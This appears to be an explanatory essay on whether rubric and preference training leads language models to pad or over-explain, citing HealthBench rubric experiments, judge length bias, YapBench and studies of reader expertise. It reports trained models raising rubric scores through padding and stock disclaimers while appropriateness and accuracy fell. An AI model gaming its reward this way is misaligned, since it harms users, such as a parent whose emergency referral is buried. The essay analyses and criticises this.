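| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.525 |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.005 |

Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer, while meeting absence criteria had no relationship to length. These correlations compare answers to the same question at different points in training, so they don't simply reflect some questions needing longer answers.

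Some of the presence criteria would reward padding directly. One example requires the response to advise consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action. The last sentence of P would probably meet this criterion, although it doesn't help anyone understand a hazard ratio. The share of criteria met also rose more for safety disclaimers of this kind than for any other category, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

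Mahmoud and colleagues used three stronger models to judge whether the trained model's answers were better than the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a 7-point scale, their ratings for completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

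Judges working without the rubric were asked about padding and drift, so they were likely to mark down long answers. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, since no reader benefits from false claims. The evidence that the mix of criteria caused these changes is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a model on a rubric with more absence criteria, which would have been a more direct test.

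### Shorter answers with surplus content

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested a length limit as a remedy. The researchers trained the small Qwen3-4B model with rubrics and measured the results on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, about whether the response makes the right decision for this user. One of these criteria is whether an emergency referral is clear or lost in other text. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the responses on both sets of criteria.

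| Training | Average characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added up, half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions for failure | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Adding up the criteria raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The overall fall was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with a model from the same family as the judge used in training.

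Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged, so the researchers conclude that length wasn't the cause. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this comparison can't show what would happen at that length. A strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model brought answers down to 4,100 characters and appropriateness back to 49.3, but mostly because the model learned little.

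The grouped criteria provide better evidence that the content of the answers mattered as well as their length. They used exactly the same wording, and the resulting answers scored almost 8 points higher on appropriateness than those with the reduced limit, despite being about 50% longer.

When a length limit forces a model to leave something out, the reward determines what it cuts. Suppose a rubric gives one point each for defining hazard, saying that trials have limitations, and recommending a health professional. A model with 25 words left could define hazard for one point or include short versions of both caveats for two. A tighter limit would strengthen the incentive to keep the caveats, which are padding, and drop the definition, which the reader needs.

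The researchers found a similar incentive when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the additive reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about 1. Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points. That material could include background a reader doesn't need, and adding it would still raise the reward.

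Grouping the criteria changes the incentive, because a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. If the first three hazard-ratio facts form a group worth three points, S and P each earn one point when the criteria are scored separately and added up, but none when the group is scored as a whole. B earns all three points either way. Scoring the group as a whole prevents the model from making up for a missing definition with an easier item from the same group.

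It can still collect points from other groups, which is probably why the answers remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Grouping also makes a mistake in the list more damaging. If the definition is in the group but the reader is a biostatistician, S loses all three points instead of two for omitting something the reader already knows. The rewritten rubric for one question about injuries after a car accident includes a group that fails if the answer leaves jargon unexplained. That condition suits a patient but would require over-explaining to a doctor.

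These results come mainly from medicine. Additive rubrics also reduced appropriateness in science and dialogue, by 11 and 7 points on a more general set of criteria, but raised it by 16 points in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

### Who decides what is unneeded?

A rubric can penalise unneeded background if someone has specified what is unneeded. The simplest way to do this is to add a general criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests one that tells the judge to check whether the response answers the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the additive rubric and from 36.8 to 43.1 with the rewritten groups, without reducing coverage in either case.

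Those gains are less impressive than they look, because the new criterion tests nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used to measure success. It was also unreliable. The judge used in training failed 54% of the untrained model's answers on it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of these failures and considered 52% unwarranted. For answers that differed only in having more detail, the figure was 67%. A criterion applied this way could teach a model to drop a definition that a nurse needs.

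Judges can also disagree about whether extra content is worth its length. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained with additive rubrics in 262 of 300 comparisons and the untrained model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained model in 15 and the untrained model in 151, with no clear preference in the rest. Both judges compared the same answers and had instructions to consider unnecessary length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given the extra completeness more weight, even though it rated almost all of the trained model's answers redundant when asked about redundancy separately.

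More specific criteria leave less room for such disagreement. One of the physicians' criteria for the baby with a fever is that the emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. Because this specifies the harm, a judge doesn't have to decide how much text is too much in general. The equivalent for a biostatistician checking a press release might be "gives the interpretation before any definition". This would penalise background that delays the reader, but not a definition at the end that they can skip.

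Whoever lists the content still has to know what the reader needs. In TREC, an assessor decided what an average newspaper reader would need. Experts wrote the rubrics for JudgmentBench and HealthBench Professional, and they may leave out a definition because they overestimate what other people know. Language models write many training rubrics, and they too can misjudge what people find difficult. Some rubrics are also written for an unstated reader. One criterion in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied requires jargon-free language that a layperson can understand, which would be wrong for a biostatistician.

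The removal test could provide better labels. It is too slow to run on every question in a training set, but developers could run it on a sample and use the results to check the lists that experts or models write.

Even with accurate labels, one list can't work for both the nurse and the biostatistician. If the definition of hazard is labelled vital, the biostatistician gets an explanation they don't need. If it is unlisted, B loses points even when the nurse is asking. If it is labelled acceptable, B isn't penalised, but S also gets full marks, whoever is asking. A developer who wants to reward B for the nurse and S for the biostatistician needs two lists and a way to tell which one applies.

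## Do models learn to over-explain for everyone?

A developer who trains on a single list, or on pooled votes, gives the nurse and the biostatistician the same kind of answer whenever they type the same question. It is natural to expect that answer to contain more background than most readers need. The argument goes like this:

1. Judges favour longer answers.
2. The records of their choices rarely say who the reader was.
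3. Training rewards the answers that please judges on average.
4. Models therefore learn to add background for every reader.

The three premises are only partly true, and they are not enough to establish the conclusion. A model could also over-explain to most of its readers without any length bias.

### How far the premises hold

Judges often favour longer answers, but crowd workers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually chose the shorter version, and several newer reward models penalise length. Training a model on judgements that favour shorter answers would push it toward saying less.

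Preference records usually don't say who the reader is, but developers can add this. In *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten models explain 2,194 concepts twice, once for the general public and once for domain experts. They turned the explanations into preference pairs with the audience named in the prompt, so the same concept could have a different winner for each audience. A small model trained on these pairs outperformed larger models from the same family. However, Jiang and colleagues labelled the winners by assuming that larger models explain better than smaller ones, not by assessing what readers needed.

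The wording of a question is also evidence of what the person asking already knows. Someone who asks whether the proportional hazards assumption held in a trial probably knows what a hazard is, and a model can learn to skip the definition for questions like that.

Training on votes rewards the answer most judges prefer, which may not be the one that pleases readers most on average, because a vote records which answer a judge chose but not how much the difference mattered. Suppose 30 of 100 readers badly need a definition and the other 70 find it slightly tedious. If they all vote for the answer that suits them, the version without the definition wins 70 to 30. A model trained on those votes learns to under-explain by leaving the definition out.

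A model can earn a reward for length by repeating itself and adding stock caveats as easily as by defining terms. Length bias alone therefore predicts longer answers, but not necessarily answers with more background.

### One answer for readers with different needs

Now suppose a developer can measure how much an answer helps each reader, and length sways nobody. A share p of the people who ask a question need a certain definition. Including it is worth 1 to each of them and costs each of the others 0.2 in time and attention. If everyone has to get the same answer, including the definition pays when

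p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.2 > 0

which means p > 0.2 / 1.2, or 1/6. If a quarter of readers need the definition, the best single answer includes it and over-explains to the other three quarters. This happens because the readers differ and a missing definition does more harm than a surplus one.

Length bias makes the problem worse. If judges add a bonus of 0.1 to the longer answer whatever it contains, the condition becomes

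p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.2 + 0.1 > 0

and the threshold falls to 0.1 / 1.2, or 1/12. The bonus changes the decision only for definitions that between 8% and 17% of readers need. Above that range the definition belongs in the answer anyway, and below it even the bonus isn't enough.

These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of surplus text:

| Cost to a reader who doesn't need the definition | Share who must need it, no length bonus | Share who must need it, bonus of 0.1 |
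|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8% | None: always include it |
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 26.7% |

Unneeded definitions probably become more burdensome as they accumulate. Suppose an answer could include ten definitions, each needed by a different 20% of readers. If each has a burden of 0.2, all ten pass the test, but the average reader needs only two. The eight surplus definitions may be more than eight times as annoying as one, and the expertise reversal effect suggests that they could also hinder an expert. A developer who judged each definition separately would miss this.

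No reader needs padding, so p is 0 in this calculation, and including it is worthwhile only if the length bonus exceeds the burden of reading it. Padding is therefore a better sign of length bias than over-explaining, because a developer with no bias would still over-explain to some readers.

### From votes to a uniform habit

With votes instead of measured benefits, the threshold can be much higher. If every reader simply votes for the answer that suits them, the version with the definition wins only when more than half of them need it. Now let length sway a share s of the readers who don't need it. The longer version wins when

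p + (1 − p) × s > 0.5

If s is 0.4, the threshold is 1/6, the same figure that served readers best in the calculation without votes. Length bias can thus correct for the fact that votes don't reflect how much a definition matters. But if s is above 0.5, the longer version wins even when nobody needs the definition.

Real votes are less predictable than this. If judges choose with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for benefits of 1 and −0.2, those who need the definition choose it 73% of the time, and those who don't need it choose it 45% of the time. The threshold is then about 18%, close to 1/6 again, because people with a weak preference often vote against it. Whether pooled votes lead to too much or too little explanation therefore depends on how consistently people with weak preferences vote.

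Whichever answer wins, reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority into something near a rule. Take the earlier example in which B, the hazard-ratio answer with background, beats the short answer S by 70 votes to 30. Suppose the starting model writes each equally often. If training fully maximises the reward minus λ times the drift from the starting model, the ratio of B to S becomes

(70 / 30)^(1/λ)

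With λ at 1, the model writes B 70% of the time, which matches B's share of the votes. With λ at 0.5 it writes B 84% of the time, and with λ at 0.1 more than 99.9%. At 0.1, the 30 biostatisticians who voted for S would almost never get it. If the votes had gone the other way, the nurses would almost never get the definition.

### When explanation impresses the judge but doesn't help

This assumes that judges can identify helpful explanations. LLM judges may give credit for explanations that don't help. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, they rated language models' explanations highly, but those explanations gave learners no advantage. The 144 participants had to learn a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits and also apply it to a blocked water system and a search through an ordered list.

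The LLM judges' criteria included helpfulness, depth and level of detail. On two other subjects, a game and a sorting method, the judges preferred explanations from the same system to compact templates written by hand. They marked the templates down for lacking context and depth, even though the templates had helped people learn in earlier experiments.

A trial of this size could miss a small benefit, and nobody compared the templates with the models' explanations among human learners. Still, if judges like these supplied the reward, a model could increase its reward by adding context that doesn't help anyone learn. This would overstate the benefit of a definition in the threshold calculation and so lower the threshold for including one, as a length bonus does.

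### Long answers to simple questions

To see how much models add when a few words would do, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced a benchmark called YapBench. It has 304 prompts of three kinds: 60 unclear inputs such as "42" or "help", 126 factual questions with a one-word or very short answer, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. A model's excess length is

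max(0, characters in the answer − characters in the baseline)

For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the baseline answer is "0", which is one character. An answer that adds the Fahrenheit figure and a note about impurities and pressure has 147 characters, so its excess is 146. The researchers took the median excess for each kind of prompt, then averaged the three medians. They tested 76 models with no instructions beyond the prompt, and counted only the visible answer, not hidden reasoning.

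| Model | Unclear input | Factual question | One line of code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
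| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

The most concise model overall was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023. The scores describe models as of the end of 2025, and newer models have since replaced even the latest ones in the table.

Many models were wordy on some kinds of prompt and brief on others. GPT-4o added about 400 characters to a line of code and fewer than 60 to an unclear message, while GPT-5.2 did roughly the reverse. These models seem to have learned different habits for different kinds of request, since a general habit of writing too much would show up on all of them.

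Borisov and colleagues found that excess length rose slightly with release date among the 57 models for which they had dates. The correlation was 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation between models. If the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.45, which includes zero. The direction differs by model family. Average excess fell from 1,427 characters in GLM-4.5 to 66 in GLM-4.7, and from 540 in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 226 in the Gemini 3 Pro preview, but it rose from 200 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 285 in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

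The benchmark can't show that preference training caused the excess, because it doesn't compare the same model before and after that training. Singhal and colleagues did make that comparison and found that answers grew longer, but they used much smaller models and more open-ended questions. Borisov and colleagues' appendix offers a hint in DeepSeek V3.2's answer to a message that contained only "1". The model's written reasoning included the option of asking what the user meant, but ended with a decision to give facts about the number because its instructions were to be helpful. The researchers had given it no such instructions, so the idea probably came from training, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to what produced its answer.

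YapBench is also a poor test of over-explaining, since its prompts need almost no background. Some of the excess is padding, such as DeepSeek V3.2's praise for the question of who discovered penicillin. Some is correct information that the user didn't request, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Occasionally it is useful background. When asked for the largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that a desert is a place with little precipitation. Without that explanation, a reader who thinks of deserts as hot might dismiss the answer as a mistake. The benchmark counts every character beyond the baseline the same way, including useful background.

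### Answers above the user's level

Evidence from real conversations suggests that models instead assume too much knowledge. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) analysed 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. For each conversation, GPT-4 Turbo rated the expertise the user showed, the expertise Copilot's replies showed, and the expertise the replies seemed to assume in the user, each on a five-level scale from novice to expert.

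Copilot's replies assumed more expertise than the user had shown in 57.4% of conversations and less in only 4.23%. But the model had labelled 63.9% of users as novices, the lowest level on the scale, so Copilot could not have underestimated them. Among the other users, the share underestimated was about 12%, which is still much lower than the rate of overestimation.

Users whose expertise Copilot underestimated seemed less satisfied. The association was weak, accounting for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction, and appeared in complex tasks but not simple ones. Users at all levels were generally more satisfied when Copilot replied at the level of a proficient or expert writer. If novices really prefer expert-level replies, training a model to please them would do little to make it simplify.

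The study can't establish that preference, though. Another model-based method estimated satisfaction from the conversation, so the figures aren't users' own ratings. A novice can also be satisfied with an answer they have misunderstood. Experts may be harder to please or ask harder questions, which would lower satisfaction in the group whose expertise Copilot could underestimate. Palta and colleagues describe all their results as correlational.

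Novices and beginners wrote more when Copilot replied at a novice or beginner level. Palta and colleagues interpret this as engagement. Longer messages might also mean these users had more to clear up, although it seems more likely that they wrote more because they could follow the replies.

The expertise labels are also uncertain, although people had checked a sample of them. Park, Tark and Gong (2026) built a similar classifier in *ExPerT* and compared its labels with people's ratings of their own expertise. It was off by 1.3 levels on average, compared with 1.6 for random guessing. In one example, a computer scientist who rated themselves an expert asked to be told everything about two task-scheduling methods. A model given only the text labelled the writer a novice because the request sounded like it was for a general overview. If GPT-4 Turbo made the same mistake with Copilot's users,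 the true rate of overestimation is lower than 57.4% and the rate of underestimation is higher.

Even if the labels are right, they don't rule out over-explaining, because an answer can be too technical and explain too much at the same time. Suppose the hazard-ratio answer adds this sentence:

> The hazard is the probability per unit of time that an event occurs in an interval, given survival to the start of that interval, in the limit as the interval shrinks to zero.

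This sentence defines hazard, so it is background. A nurse who needs the definition probably can't use it in this form, and a biostatistician who can follow it doesn't need it. GPT-4 Turbo would probably rate the sentence as written for an expert. A novice-to-expert scale measures how difficult the text is, but not how much of it a reader already knows.

### Adapting to a known reader

If models over-explain because they lack information about who is asking, providing it should help. Park and colleagues tested this with 40 people, mainly students, who used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. For each question, participants rated their own expertise and received two answers, an ordinary one and one written for their stated level. Average satisfaction was 3.71 out of 5 with the ordinary answers and 4.36 with the adapted ones.

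Sixteen of the participants later returned to rate new answers to their old questions, this time from OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The researchers added a third kind of answer, for which a model had inferred the person's expertise from the text of the question and the rhythm of their typing:

| Self-rated expertise | Answers rated | Ordinary answer | Adapted to self-rating | Adapted to inferred expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
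| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Experts and novices gave the ordinary answers nearly the same ratings. If those answers had suited novices but over-explained to experts, experts should have rated them clearly lower. Both groups also preferred the adapted answers. Intermediate users gained least from the adaptation, which would make sense if ordinary answers suit someone in the middle, roughly where earlier studies placed models' default reader. However, only 25 of the ratings came from people who considered themselves experts on the question. The prompt also changed detail, terminology and conceptual difficulty together, so the ratings can't show whether experts liked having fewer definitions or just more technical language.

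Inferring expertise worked about as well as asking for it when the system had already seen ten questions from the same person, along with that person's own ratings of their expertise. With these examples, its average error was 0.40 levels using both text and typing, and 0.49 using text alone. For someone new, it had to rely on examples from other people and did worse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that collecting typing data also raises concerns about privacy and about people whose disabilities affect how they type.

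In a small study by Panigrahi and August, 16 participants, most of them academics, explored scientific topics they knew little about. Thirteen found that a conventional chatbot's answers varied in complexity, sometimes giving too much or too little information or jargon. Seven described the level they wanted in follow-up messages, including four who had not yet tried the researchers' alternative, a slider for making an answer simpler or more complex. The problem here seems to be inconsistency more than over-explaining for everyone.

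When participants moved the slider toward simpler text, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter answers. A model may struggle to use less jargon and write shorter answers at the same time, because replacing jargon with explanations usually takes more words. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of an assistant for test-takers, instead describes instructions to give novices more detail, step-by-step directions and little jargon, and to be succinct with experts while offering them deeper knowledge. A model could keep a novice's answer short and still limit jargon by covering fewer points and using the saved words to explain the rest.

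The instructions for that assistant treat depth and length separately, but the models in Panigrahi and August's main experiment often added length for senior readers without adding technical depth. Evaluation criteria can encourage this. Jiang and colleagues had LLM judges score explanations of well-being concepts. The judges considered conciseness in explanations for the general public but not in those for experts, which earned credit for depth, critique and references. An expert-level explanation could therefore include unnecessary definitions without losing points.

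Writing for experts also seemed to make the explanations less accurate. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy score fell from 4.72 out of 5 for the general public to 3.41 for experts, and o4-mini's from 4.73 to 3.72. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to invented or incorrect details. But the judges measured accuracy by comparing each definition with those in Wikipedia and a dictionary, so a correct definition written for experts may also have lost points for being worded differently. If the errors are real, a model that replaces basic background with more advanced material could leave an expert worse off.

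### What developers ask for

Developers can also set the length of answers directly instead of leaving it to preferences. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to *Introducing the Model Spec*, the first version, from 2024, asked models to be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". This discourages padding but doesn't specify the reader, and an answer that is thorough for a biostatistician may be incomplete for a nurse.

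OpenAI classed that rule as a guideline, a default the model should follow unless something more important applies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that personalisation in ChatGPT must never override principles above the guideline level, which leaves room to adapt defaults such as length to the user. But *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the spec as a target, not a description of how models already behave.

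In May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT that is less verbose and uses less excess formatting, and described its answers as more to the point "without losing substance". eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports that its answers use about 30% fewer words and 29% fewer lines. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes release notes saying a later version would give even fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers.

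So even if preference training does make answers longer, developers can notice and reverse it. But a model could use 30% fewer words by dropping either restatement and caveats or definitions that a minority of readers need, and the word count wouldn't show which. In the threshold calculation, replacing the length bonus of 0.1 with a penalty of 0.1 raises the threshold to 0.3 / 1.2, or 1/4. The model would then leave out a definition that a fifth of readers need, although including it would do more good than harm.

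A general verbosity setting, like the one in GPT-5.4, has the same limitation. A nurse could choose a higher setting and a biostatistician a lower one, but the nurse would also get longer answers on subjects they know well.

Personal context could help. GPT-5.5 Instant can draw on past chats, files and connected email, and those sources may already show that the person asking about a hazard ratio is a nurse. But a person's job is only a rough guide to what they need explained. Park and colleagues' participants rated their expertise differently from one subtopic to the next, and revised their ratings during a session as they learned more or met unfamiliar ideas. A nurse who needed the definition of hazard at the start of a conversation may not need it ten minutes later.
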